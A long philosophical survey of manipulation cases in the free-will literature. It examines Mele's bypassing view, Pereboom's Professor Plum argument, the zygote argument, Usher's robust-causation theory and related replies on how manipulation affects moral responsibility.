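Mele takes the kind of inability mentioned at the end from Daniel Dennett's discussion of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other than make his protest. Luther saw so clearly what he had to do that he couldn't bring himself to do anything else, though nothing was wrong with his self-control.

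Suppose Sally could have spared George, but only to enjoy frightening him for another week. That pleasure came from Chuck, so her ability to spare George doesn't make her responsible. Suppose instead that the psychologists had overlooked her affection for George's elderly mother, and Sally could have spared him for his mother's sake. She would then have had a reason of her own to spare him, and the condition would not excuse her.

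Mele's four clauses are together enough to excuse an agent, but he doesn't claim that satisfying them is the only way to be excused. So if one of the clauses is false, the agent isn't necessarily to blame, and we need some other reason to decide whether she is. This matters a great deal for indoctrination, which hardly ever satisfies all four.

The condition excuses people with a certain kind of past, but it doesn't require responsible people to have had any particular past. Fischer and Mark Ravizza also require an agent to have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions, by coming to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly praise or blame. Mele objects with the case of Phil, who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target of praise or blame. Surgeons replace this belief overnight with its opposite.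 In the morning, Phil helps a charity build a house, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him the belief that he deserves it. Unlike Sally, he still has the values he had before.

### Natalie and the storm

Perhaps we excuse Sally only because we are angry with the psychologists. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, discuss a similar case without any psychologists. Natalie was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house in the night and changed her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates much as Sally did, and kills her neighbour.

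If Sally has an excuse, Natalie seems to have one too. The storm bypassed Natalie's capacities just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's, so the bypassing view excuses both. Read literally, Mele's clauses wouldn't cover Natalie, because they mention manipulation and manipulators. But De Marco replaces "manipulation" with "bypassing" and explains that Mele intends his view to apply even when nobody has manipulated the agent.

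According to De Marco and Cyr, philosophers who trace Sally's excuse to the psychologists' will are often happy to accept that agents like Natalie are responsible. This counts heavily against their view, because Natalie had no more say in what happened to her than Sally did. The two do differ in what other people owe them. The psychologists wronged Sally and should make amends to her, as Al should to Bianca, while nobody owes Natalie anything for the storm.

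Xiaofei Liu argues that if we excuse people because of natural bypassing, we will have to excuse everyone. He imagines a man named Plum, who grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. The signals shape his character and reasoning, yet he thinks like an ordinary person. He eventually commits a murder. If Plum is not responsible because he didn't control those influences, then nobody in a deterministic world seems to be responsible, since everyone's character has causes that they didn't control.

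De Marco replies that whether Plum is excused depends on what the signals did. If they suddenly reversed values that Plum had held for years, he has the same excuse as Natalie, which very few people have. If they were only one influence among many on a character that developed in the usual way, the fact that they bypassed his capacities isn't enough to excuse him. But the bypassing view can't excuse an agent whom someone designed before birth to commit a murder, as in Mele's zygote argument, because he never had earlier values for the designer to replace.

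### Are her present values enough?

Talbert thinks the new Sally is blameworthy. (He discusses an earlier version of the story, in which her name is Beth.) On his view, blame is a response to the ill will or disregard people show in their actions. To know whether someone has shown ill will, we need to know what she took to be a reason for acting, but not where she got her tendency to see it as one.

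Talbert doesn't hold every manipulated agent responsible. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers act without their own desires or judgement playing any part. Talbert excuses them because their acts show nothing about what they value. He would usually also excuse someone driven by an overwhelming urge to do something she sees no point in. He takes an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined being disposed to turn on every radio he saw without wanting to hear anything. Sally, by contrast, weighs George's life against her own pleasure and decides that his life matters less.

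One could object that these values aren't really Sally's, or even that the woman who wakes up isn't Sally. Talbert answers that the values a person acts on must be hers in the sense that matters for blame, as long as they guide her judgement in the normal way. If the old Sally no longer exists, we can still ask how to respond to the person who has taken her place.

Talbert also asks us to consider the victims. Suppose Sally had only injured George. Talbert thinks that if we tell George he may not blame her, we are asking him to treat what she did as an accident or an attack by a wild animal, when a calm and reflective person chose to hurt him. Defenders of the bypassing view can reply that George may recognise her malice and still think it unfair to hold it against her. Suppose a hospital gives a gentle man a drug that makes him coldly spiteful until morning, and he carefully works out the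 cruellest thing he could say to his nurse and says it. She would be right to feel that he meant it, but I doubt that she should expect the kind of apology she would want from a man who had always been spiteful.

Talbert's other main argument is about Chuck, who made himself a wholehearted killer, but only because that life already appealed to him, and he didn't choose to find it appealing. If Sally is excused because she didn't choose her values, it seems that Chuck should be excused too, because he didn't choose the values that led him to choose his present ones. The search for an original choice could go back forever, or at least to Chuck's infancy.

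This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks people must create their own values to be responsible. Mele doesn't think they must. He points out that if children ever become responsible for anything, there must be a first time when they are responsible for an act even though they were not responsible for any of the attitudes that led to it. On his account, Sally is excused because someone destroyed the values she was responsible for and replaced them with opposite ones, which nobody did to Chuck.

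That answers the regress, but one can still ask why the loss should matter so much. Cyr argues in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* that if someone can be responsible for acting on a character she has purely by luck, as children presumably are at first, then so can a manipulated agent, whose character is also a matter of luck. Talbert seems right that the killing expresses contempt for George, and that the contempt is now Sally's. But she had felt it for less than a day, after spending many years making herself into someone who couldn't have felt it, so it would be harsh to treat her exactly as we treat Chuck.

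If psychologists instead gave Chuck Sally's old values, he might spend the next day doing good deeds. Many people would judge that he deserves no credit for them, just as Sally deserves no blame. But De Marco and Cyr report that some philosophers do praise him. They think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which the new Chuck has and the new Sally may have lost. On this view, Sally is excused because of what she can't do now, not because of how she lost the ability. But the old Chuck may be equally unable to respond to moral reasons, which would seem to excuse him too. Defenders of the view who want to blame him could answer that he destroyed the ability himself.

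### How much responsibility is left?

Responsibility can come in degrees. Cyr thinks that a history like Sally's can reduce responsibility but can't by itself remove it. He argues that responsibility depends partly on control, that control comes in degrees, and that a person has less control over an act if she had no control over the character it came from. In a milder case of Mele's, Beth is a philosopher with a full and varied life, and her colleague Ann works twelve hours a day. A university dean has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values, and Beth then stays late to review a manuscript. On Cyr's view, Beth is responsible for staying late, but less so than Ann would be.

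According to De Marco and Cyr, Michael McKenna has suggested a different compromise, in which manipulated agents are as responsible for what they do as anyone else with the same values, but are responsible for fewer things. Chuck can be responsible both for killing Don and for being the kind of man who would, while Sally can be responsible only for killing George. McKenna doesn't have to say how much a given history reduces her blame, but his view makes her as responsible for killing George as Chuck is for killing Don. Cyr's view fits better with the feeling that she should be blamed less for the killing, though he gives no way to measure how much less.

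People's values can also change radically without brainwashing. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, quotes Nomy Arpaly's remark that some ordinary conversions are "just as uninvited" as a brainwashed person's change of values. Suppose a despicable man has a sudden religious experience, acquires new values and gives his savings to the poor. Cyr would give him some credit, but less than someone who had worked for years to become generous. This view seems more plausible than giving him full credit or none, and it suggests that people are less responsible than they suppose for what they do soon after a transformative experience.

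### Upbringing and indoctrination

Nobody could bring up a child without giving it ends it didn't choose. A baby has no developed capacity to assess values, so its parents have nothing yet to bypass. They can, however, help that capacity grow or stunt it.

In Susan Wolf's example, which Talbert describes, a vicious dictator raises his son JoJo to share his values. As an adult, JoJo can't see that what he does is wrong. Mele's condition doesn't excuse him, because he never had a long-standing set of decent values for his father to replace. Wolf excuses him because of this inability, and his childhood matters only because it explains why he has it. If a blow to the head had caused the same inability, she should excuse him too.

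Robert Alton Harris was a real murderer who had suffered terrible abuse as a child. People who hear only about his crimes tend to condemn him without reservation, but find it hard to keep doing so once they hear about his childhood. Cyr compares this with films that reveal a villain's past so that the audience judges him less severely. Such a past may show that the man had less control over what he became. But it can also make people pity the child he was, and they can feel that pity without judging how much control the adult had. So knowing that someone suffered isn't enough to tell us how far to excuse him.

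Children with settled habits are harder to judge. Mele imagines a nice little boy called Mickey, who is just old enough to be responsible for a few things. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Mickey wasn't yet morally responsible for his old values, so Mele's four clauses don't all apply. McKenna argues about similar children that it makes no difference how they got their first values, since these are a matter of luck anyway. Mele is still inclined to excuse Mickey, because the boy had already learned a little from the results of his behaviour and adjusted it, and would probably never have been so unkind if the manipulators had left him alone.

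Indoctrination can also begin in childhood and last for years. De Marco and Cyr discuss a case of Gideon Yaffe's in which someone keeps a boy in a dark room from an early age, to make him docile and unlikely ever to oppose the monarch. Another boy grows up in the same conditions through misfortune. Yaffe thinks that only the captor takes away freedom in a special sense, because he watches for signs that the boy is developing differently and would put him back on course, while no one would do this to the other boy. Leaders of many closed sects similarly watch for doubt and act quickly to suppress it. But if the captor died after the boy had become docile, the boy's mental habits would still limit him, and he would be no better equipped to question what he had learned.

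The next case involves grooming. Owen is a lonely student of twenty who dislikes violence. An older man befriends him, pays his rent and introduces him to a group that attacks government officials. Over two years the man asks Owen for larger and larger favours. Owen carries a parcel, then hides a stranger for a week, then lies to his sister about where he has been. After each favour, the man tells Owen it shows how committed he is. Owen sees less and less of anyone who would disagree. Finally he sets fire to an official's car with the official inside, and by then he wants the official dead.

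Owen doesn't satisfy Mele's condition, because his change was neither sudden nor very recent. He also made decisions along the way that he could have made differently. But this doesn't make him fully responsible. The older man used Owen's loneliness, kept other opinions away from him and probably told him some lies, so he manipulated Owen's beliefs about means as well as his ends. How much Owen is to blame seems to depend on how often he had a real chance to reconsider. He had many chances to wonder about the parcel, but perhaps very few to wonder about killing, after a year in which everyone he spoke to approved of it.

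The speed of a change also seems unlikely to matter for its own sake. Suppose the psychologists had changed Sally over two years, altering one small value each night and removing any reluctance she felt about the previous night's change. This would excuse her as much as the single operation did. Slow changes usually leave people more responsible because their old values have time to interfere. If a manipulator prevents that, a gradual change excuses them as much as a sudden one.

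### Keeping an implanted end

Even if Sally has an excuse on the day after the operation, Talbert thinks it would be absurd to say ten years later that she had done nothing praiseworthy or blameworthy in all that time. Mele says manipulated agents are not responsible "for a time", and Talbert asks what could later make them responsible. Sally can't become responsible merely by reflecting on her values and deciding to keep them, because she would be judging the implanted values by those same values. For the same reason, later becoming able to shed them might not help.

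Cyr answers that responsibility grows as a person reflects on her values, shapes them and endorses them, which is also how children gradually become responsible for what they do. Talbert's worry about tainted reflection applies to children too, since a child has to assess what her parents taught her with a mind they helped form. If that kept people from making their values their own, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. So reflection must be able to help a person make her values her own even when it starts from values she didn't choose.

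But how much reflection helps depends on what she has to reflect with besides the implanted values. Suppose doctors tell Sally the day after the operation what happened and offer to restore her old values. She refuses because she finds kindness contemptible. That refusal comes entirely from Chuck's values, so it is no better evidence of her responsibility than the killing was. If she refuses again ten years later, after making friends, hearing other people's objections and seeing what her cruelty has done to them, the refusal is much more her own. If the implanted values were so firmly fixed that none of this could affect her, the ten years might make no difference.

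Owen can become responsible much sooner, because the older man didn't erase everything Owen cared about. Owen still loves his sister. If she finds him and shows him photographs of the official's children, he has some reason of his own to listen. If he walks away to avoid having doubts, he is partly responsible for still holding the group's ends when he next acts on them. This wouldn't make him responsible for the attack he already carried out, because keeping an end today can't give him control over what he did last month. It would also be unfair to count his silence as acceptance if the group would hurt him for leaving.

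### An end adopted after argument

When Colm persuades Dara over several months that the man in the warehouse deserves to die, he too gives her an end she wouldn't otherwise have had. But he does it openly, by offering her reasons. Todd describes rational persuasion as influence that goes through a person's capacity to reflect instead of bypassing it. Dara still has the values she had before, and she can use them to find fault with what Colm says. She can also ask other people what they think, or stop listening. If she comes to agree with him, it is because she judged his reasons good enough.

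She has little excuse under either Mele's condition or Cyr's appeal to control. Her new end came from another person, as it does when the neuroscientists alter her, but this time she took part in acquiring it. She could have rejected Colm's arguments, even if she could never have thought of them herself.

Her responsibility depends largely on whether Colm was really open with her. If he kept her from sleeping, drove away her friends or hid the best objections to his view, then some of what looked like argument was closer to what happened to Owen, and she would be less responsible to that extent. She would not be less responsible simply because Colm argued well, since people adopt many of their best ends because somebody persuaded them, and they usually expect some credit for having listened.

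## Dividing responsibility by strength of control

The bypassing view excuses Sally and Natalie for the same reason, although psychologists changed Sally and a storm changed Natalie. Some philosophers think this overlooks an important difference, since somebody chose what Sally would do but not what Natalie would do. If this difference matters, then the more firmly another person controlled what a manipulated agent did, the less responsible she may be. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly in response to two arguments against compatibilism that each begin with a manipulated agent.

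### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom imagines four histories for one murder. In all of them Professor Plum weighs his reasons and kills Ms White for selfish ones, and causes beyond his control determine his decision. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes a recent version of the cases:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have killed her otherwise.
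2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't control him directly.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum just as selfish.
4. Plum is an ordinary, often selfish man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed. Plum acts in character, and he wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. He would have responded to different reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

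Pereboom then argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between neighbouring cases could make him responsible in one and not in the other. It follows that he isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true. Pereboom doesn't think the involvement of other people in some of the cases matters. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had come into existence by chance did to him what the neuroscientists do.

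Mele's zygote argument moves the manipulation back before birth. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its deterministic laws, and she works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges it best to steal a wallet, and steals it. Bernie is exactly like him, except that Bernie's zygote formed in the usual way.

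According to the argument, Ernie isn't responsible for the theft, and the origin of his zygote makes no relevant difference, so Bernie isn't responsible either. On the bypassing view, the two men don't differ, because Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to replace.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

A compatibilist can answer either argument by rejecting one of its premises. The hard-line reply is that the manipulated agent is responsible. The soft-line reply is that he isn't responsible, or is less responsible, but that he differs from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. Frankfurt takes the hard line on nearly every case, while other compatibilists decide case by case.

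As Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, John Martin Fischer thinks that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the designers' intentions operate only at the beginning of his life. Fischer denies that Plum is responsible in Case 1, where the manipulation is direct and immediate, because the process that produces the decision isn't Plum's own. He had earlier held Plum responsible in Case 1 too, because Plum had always acted on this process and had made it his own. The two verdicts may be compatible if the earlier one concerned an older version of Case 1, discussed by Usher (2018) in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, in which the neuroscientists influence Plum by radio from birth. Plum could perhaps make a lifelong influence his own, but he would have no time to do this if someone pressed a button just before he deliberated.

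Michael McKenna defends a hard line by running Pereboom's argument backwards from Case 4. There, an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, as Pereboom says, she should also be undecided about Case 1. This is a fair reply to the argument as Pereboom states it. But most people who hear about the button aren't undecided, and McKenna has to explain why their reaction should count for so little. According to De Marco and Cyr, he suggests that people's intuitions about responsibility developed alongside ordinary practices and become indecisive in cases this strange.

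Soft-line replies face a different difficulty. Once a compatibilist has named the feature that distinguishes Plum from an ordinary man, an opponent can look for a new case without that feature, as Ernie's case does for the bypassing view. Todd has also argued that incompatibilists need only show that Ernie is less to blame than people normally are, not that he is blameless. Determinism would then reduce everyone's blame, which Todd thinks no compatibilist can accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept this. Still, anyone who wants to reduce Plum's responsibility while holding ordinary people fully responsible has to find a difference between them.

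### Which cause is the source?

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the difference in the causes of the act. They think an act usually has one earlier cause whose connection to it is more stable than the other causes' when circumstances vary. They call this cause the causal source, and they hold that a person is fully responsible for an act only if that source is in her own reasoning and decisions.

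According to De Marco and Cyr, two tests determine how invariant a causal connection is. The first keeps the circumstances the same and changes the cause. An expert darts player hits the triple twenty when she aims for it and the bullseye when she aims for that, so her decision, unlike a beginner's, is a good guide to where the dart lands. The second test keeps the cause the same and changes the circumstances. A shot through the heart kills whether or not a doctor is nearby, but a shot in the leg may kill only if help is far away. One connection is more invariant than another if it does better on both tests. X is the causal source of Y if X has the most invariant connection to Y among all Y's earlier causes.

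Ernie's decision to steal the wallet does quite well on these tests, but Deery and Nahmias think that Diana's does better. Suppose that as Ernie is about to steal the wallet, his sister messages him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. Ernie couldn't have allowed for a message he didn't know about, but Diana would have foreseen it and made a different zygote. Her decision therefore leads to the theft in more circumstances than his does, and she is its source. Nobody designed Bernie to steal, so his own decision is the source of his theft.

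The two tests can conflict, though. Tierney and David Glick describe a mob boss who orders a hitman to kill someone. The link between the boss's decision and the murder holds up better when circumstances change, but the hitman settles when and how the victim dies, so changes in his decision correspond more closely to changes in the murder. Neither decision does better on both tests, so the murder has no clear source. Perhaps asking for a single source of the murder is too coarse, since the boss seems to be the source of the fact that the victim dies, and the hitman of when and how he dies.

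### Usher's three conditions

Usher starts by explaining purposeful action with a comparison from William James. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in their way, but Romeo climbs over a wall built between him and Juliet. Usher calls Romeo's ability to keep pursuing a goal by adjusting to obstacles "teleological control". A driver who turns right has it if she could have steered round something in the road and still made the turn, even if a fault in the steering would have stopped her from turning left. So on Usher's view she can be responsible even if she couldn't have done otherwise.

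Usher measures this control by how robustly the action leads to its result. One way is to hold the action fixed, consider circumstances close to the actual ones, and find the share in which the result still occurs. Usher compares three killings. In the first, a man shoots his victim in the heart. In the second, he wants his victim dead but lets him escape through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies, and the victim dies there. In the third, he keeps shooting until he is sure his victim is dead. Usher thinks the man is least responsible for the death in the jungle and most responsible for the death after repeated shots. This ranking seems reasonable as a measure of how far each death was the man's doing, but not of how wicked he was, since he wanted his victim dead every time.

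Usher's theory has three conditions, which he labels RC for robust causation:

- **RC1.** How responsible an agent is for an outcome of her action depends on how robust the causal chain is from the intention and beliefs behind the action to the outcome.
- **RC2.** An agent is responsible for an action if it can be traced robustly to her own mental states and no further back.
- **RC3.** Suppose an agent uses teleological control to bring about something that promotes her long-term goals, while another agent has teleological control over those goals. Her degree of responsibility then depends on the difference between the control she exercised and the control the other agent exercised over her.

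RC1 starts from intentions because people sometimes make up their minds only after a struggle. A woman who nearly decided against a robbery had desires that could easily have led to a different decision, but Usher doesn't think this makes her less responsible for the robbery.

RC2 depends on a distinction from the mathematics of changing systems: a system near an attractor returns to its course after a small disturbance, while a system at a bifurcation can be sent somewhere else by one. Usher illustrates an attractor with a simulated predator that heads at every step toward its prey's current position. The prey turns at random, but the faster predator closes in on it in all twenty runs. A person carrying out a plan resembles the predator. The process that made her someone who would form that plan is usually more like a series of bifurcations, because slightly different genes, friends or accidents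 could have made her different. In that case the robust chain stops with her, and Usher thinks this can happen whether or not determinism is true.

These conditions cover only the control that responsibility requires. Usher also requires that the agent's capacity for practical reasoning be intact and that the act serve what the agent cares about. Someone with schizophrenia who kills because voices tell him that he must save the world may have excellent control over the killing, but he isn't morally responsible for it.

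In Usher's theory, Plum's responsibility is a matter of degree. It is lowest in the older version of Case 1, where the neuroscientists can make whatever adjustments they need throughout his life. In Case 2 it depends on how much the programming prevents him from acting unselfishly, and in Case 3 on how effective the training was. In Case 4 nobody controls his goals, so he has as much responsibility as anyone. Usher agrees with Pereboom that there is no sharp border between the cases, but the small differences between neighbouring cases add up, as small differences in height do between a short man and a tall one.

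### Three influences on a theft

This example uses invented numbers and treats the difference in RC3 as a simple subtraction. Tess steals a painting from a gallery. Once she intends to take it, she would succeed in 90 of 100 nearby circumstances, such as the guard coming round early or a door sticking. Her control over the theft is therefore 0.90. The other person's control is the share of nearby circumstances in which his influence would give her the goals that lead her to steal.

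In one version, a friend tells her over lunch that rich collectors deserve to lose their paintings. This changes her mind only because she has just lost her job, and it would have worked in 5 out of 100 circumstances. In another, a sect has spent years teaching her to take from the rich, and would have succeeded in 60 of the 100. In the last, a controller has put a device in her brain and corrects every movement away from the goals he has chosen, so he would succeed in all 100.

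| Influence | Tess's control over the theft | Other person's control over her goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's advice | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Indoctrination | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Controller who corrects every deviation | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The results are in the order one would hope for. Usher says that a friend's advice doesn't reduce responsibility at all, because it has no robust effect on what the other person intends, so he would probably ignore the 0.05 and leave Tess with 0.90. The result in the controller's case is negative, which presumably means that Tess has no responsibility, since it is hard to see what a negative amount could be.

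Subtraction gives odder results if Tess is a clumsy thief. Suppose she would get the painting in only 50 circumstances out of 100. After the indoctrination, the difference would be 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, and she would have no responsibility. A skilled thief from the same sect would still have 0.30. Clumsiness may make the loss of the painting less her doing, but it doesn't affect how much the sect controlled her goals.

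We could avoid this by multiplying each thief's control over the theft by the share of circumstances in which the sect would have failed. The skilled thief then gets 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and the clumsy one 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Anyone under the controller gets zero. Usher says only that responsibility depends on the difference, so he isn't committed to subtraction, but using multiplication would mean revising RC3.

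Under either rule, someone has to decide which circumstances count as nearby. If they include a childhood in which Tess had a sceptical aunt, the sect's share might fall a lot. What she would have wanted without the sect also matters. If she had always meant to rob collectors, she would have had that goal in nearly all 100 circumstances, but the sect wouldn't be the cause.

Upbringing is a further difficulty. Usher says that good education produces people with different values and ways of thinking, whereas indoctrination makes them uniform. This is plausible for politics and religion. But good parents try hard to make sure their children won't be cruel, and many of them would succeed in almost any circumstances. RC3 seems to imply that the better they are at this, the less credit their children deserve for being kind.

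### When the manipulator changes only beliefs

RC3 concerns only an agent's goals, so it doesn't cover Bianca, who attacks Clint because Al has convinced her that Clint has a bomb. Al doesn't change her goal of saving innocent people. If she had a good chance of reaching Clint wherever he stood, she is highly responsible under RC1 for the harm she does him.

RC2 has a different implication. Suppose Al has prepared more forged evidence in case she has doubts, so that he would have got her to attack in almost any nearby circumstances. Her attack can be traced robustly past her own mental states to his, so she isn't its earliest robust source and, taken literally, RC2 doesn't make her responsible for it. If odd lighting misleads her instead, she might have seen the truth by standing a step to the left, so the robust chain stops with her and she is responsible. The same is true if Al tells a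 weak lie that happens to work.

This conflicts with Renzo's assumption that Bianca is equally responsible whether a lie or an illusion misleads her. Renzo explains the difference between the cases by what Al owes Bianca, which is the basis of his Pre-emption Principle. Under RC2, the difference depends on who controlled the attack. RC2 is plausible about control, since Al brought about Clint's death more surely than the lighting could have. But it is less convincing about blame, since Bianca's excuse of blameless ignorance is equally good in both cases.

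RC2 is also all or nothing, and Usher presents it as a simplification of his view. The obvious extension is to apply RC3 to control over an agent's intention, however the manipulator achieves it. Usher already writes about a friend's impact on Plum's intention when he discusses advice. If Bianca's control over the attack were 0.90 and Al's control over her intention were 0.80, she would be left with a responsibility of 0.10.

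However, this would let Othello off too lightly. Iago also has an answer to every doubt, and he may control Othello's intention as firmly as Al controls Bianca's. But his plan works only because Othello is willing to kill an unfaithful wife, and Iago didn't make him willing. Another husband might have believed everything Iago said and still not killed her.

The case of the mob boss suggests a better extension, which is to ask who is the source of each part of what happened. Bianca is the source of the fact that she uses force against someone she takes to be a bomber, and Al is the source of the fact that her target is innocent. Othello is the source of the fact that he answers supposed infidelity with murder, and Iago is the source of the fact that he supposes it. Bianca's part is easy to defend, unlike Othello's. This extension also preserves the distinction between ends and means, which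 is lost if the theory covers only how strongly someone controls an intention.

Even then, the extended theory would need to account for honest persuasion. A determined teacher may keep explaining long division until her pupil understands it. She controls what he believes as robustly as Al controls what Bianca believes, but the pupil deserves full credit for his answers. The difference seems to be that the teacher would probably fail if the method didn't work, because her pupil could check the results. Al would have convinced Bianca that Clint had a bomb even if Clint hadn't had one. Strength of control doesn't capture this difference, which is close to Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons.

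### Rain on the day of the theft

Usher agrees with Deery and Nahmias that strong control by a manipulator reduces an agent's responsibility, but they disagree about whether Diana has such control over Ernie. Usher thinks she doesn't, because Diana's calculations apply only to the world as it actually was when she made the zygote. If the background circumstances later changed and it rained on the day of the theft, Ernie might stay at home, and Diana could do nothing about it. Diana causes the theft only in the actual circumstances, so Ernie is its earliest robust source. Usher therefore takes the hard line on Ernie and the soft line on Plum, whose neuroscientists could have adjusted for rain.

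Deery and Nahmias allow Diana to know about a change in advance and choose a zygote to suit it, while Usher holds fixed the zygote she actually made and changes the weather afterwards. His approach follows from his measure of control, which holds the action fixed. But he applies this less strictly to murderers. He says that if the victim had been standing somewhere else, the murderer would have pointed the gun there, and he counts this as part of the murderer's control. It isn't clear why Diana's ability to choose a different zygote shouldn't also count as part of her control.

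Usher could reply that the murderer can see where his victim is, while Diana has finished her work before it rains. But in a deterministic world, different weather would require either a different past or a break in the laws of nature. If the past had been different, Diana would have known. She couldn't have allowed for a break in the laws, but that may be too much to ask of anyone who works by prediction.

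The disagreement would largely disappear if Diana had used a cruder method, such as programming Ernie with a general weakness for stealing wallets. Usher accepts that Ernie might then have stolen in many different circumstances, and that Diana's control would have reduced his responsibility.

Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism wouldn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. If so, an argument that relies on Diana's perfect predictions can't show that determinism would rule out human free will. De Marco and Cyr reply that people often carry out long-term plans without perfect foresight and can manipulate one another in the same way. This is a good reply for manipulators in general, but it helps less with Diana, who has to settle a theft thirty years ahead and can't make corrections later.

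### Watchful, dead and lucky manipulators

Gideon Yaffe describes a captor who keeps a boy docile by watching for signs of change. He calls this tracking, and thinks it takes away freedom because it leaves fewer lives open to the boy. Yaffe is interested mainly in ordinary indoctrination, and *Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett 2015) also starts there. Garnett argues that indoctrination is wrong because of what it does to a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy, and that this also explains the more fanciful cases.

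Tracking has this result only if it is effective. As De Marco and Cyr report, Yaffe describes a monarch who is determined to stop anyone from rescuing a prisoner but can't get his servants to obey. The monarch doesn't take away the prisoner's freedom in the special way that the captor does. Yaffe also thinks something could track a person without intending anything, as a robotic tutor might. On both points he is close to Usher, who is interested in how reliably someone gets a result.

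But readiness to intervene isn't enough to excuse anyone. In a well-known type of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors Frank and will make him choose a certain option if he isn't going to choose it himself. Frank chooses it for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Fewer lives are open to Frank too, yet many philosophers think he is fully responsible. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Yaffe could require that the manipulator actually intervene. Usher would agree, because he thinks someone who merely stands by has no causal role in the choice.

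De Marco and Cyr then consider manipulators who don't watch. Suppose Sally's psychologists die as soon as they finish operating on her. She has as good an excuse as before, so a theory that excuses her only while someone is ready to correct her must be wrong. They think this counts against Usher. He does emphasise manipulators who can intervene, but he also says that a skilful enough free kick can be robust, and David Beckham has no control over the ball once he has kicked it. If the psychologists changed Sally so thoroughly that she would have killed George in almost any circumstances, their control was robust even if they died before she killed him.

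Luck is a more serious problem for RC3. In another of De Marco and Cyr's cases, an apprentice neurosurgeon tries to turn a gentle woman called Nelida into a killer. He succeeds by luck, and she kills her neighbour Juan. Most of his later patients die during surgery, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. The surgeon had little control over how Nelida turned out, so RC3 would leave her with most of the responsibility for the killing. Yet she had no more say in what happened to her than Sally did, and it is hard to see why her surgeon's lack of skill should make her more to blame.

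De Marco and Cyr also describe Mac, who is driving a truck carrying a machine that can transform people's values by radio. He hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal reaches Claudia on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac was on his way to use the machine on somebody else. In the other, he was on his way to do exactly this to Claudia, and when he learns what has happened, he decides he needn't do anything more.

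In the second version, Mac would have changed Claudia later that day if the cup hadn't fallen. His plan is therefore robustly connected with the killing, and theories like Deery and Nahmias's seem to imply that he is its source. In the first version, nothing before Claudia's own decision is as robustly connected with the killing, so they imply that she is the source. But the accident affected her in the same way in both versions, so a plan that Mac never had to carry out shouldn't excuse her.

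Other philosophers base the excuse on what the manipulator intended. Robyn Repko Waller holds that an agent deserves less blame for an act if another person effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the agent got that person to do so. This would reduce Nelida's blame, since her surgeon intended the killing. But De Marco and Cyr imagine that Sally also kills a neighbour, Henry, who sees her getting rid of George's body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second killing, so Waller's view doesn't reduce Sally's blame for it. Yet the view would reduce a man's blame, if only slightly, for eating a chocolate bar at a friend's suggestion.

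RC3 does better in both cases. Its verdict depends on how firmly the psychologists controlled Sally's goals, regardless of which killings they had in mind. If they reliably made her ruthless, that reduces her responsibility for killing Henry as well as George. The friend who suggests a chocolate bar has hardly any control over anyone's goals. So the restriction to goals that makes RC3 unhelpful with deceivers is an advantage here.

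A bypassing view also handles Nelida, Claudia and both of Sally's killings, because it makes responsibility depend only on what happened to the person, not on who did it or why. But it fails to excuse Ernie. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every current view has some counterintuitive implication. One could hold both views, excusing Nelida because an operation destroyed her old values and excusing Ernie, if he deserves an excuse, because of Diana's control. This would be less tidy than a single theory, but some philosophers already doubt that one theory can handle every case of manipulation.

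### Is Plum making a decision at all?

Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't decide to kill White at all in Case 1, which is a more basic problem than a lack of freedom. The argument starts from a puzzle about intentional action. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire has caused what he wanted, but he hasn't let go intentionally, because the desire caused the movement in the wrong way. Philosophers call this causal deviance.

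In one kind of deviance, which John Bishop calls heteromesial, the causal chain from the agent's intention to her behaviour passes through someone else's intentional action. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who can read his intentions from his brain and decides, on one occasion, to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. Peacocke's body does what he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. Most philosophers who discuss the example agree that Peacocke hasn't acted intentionally.

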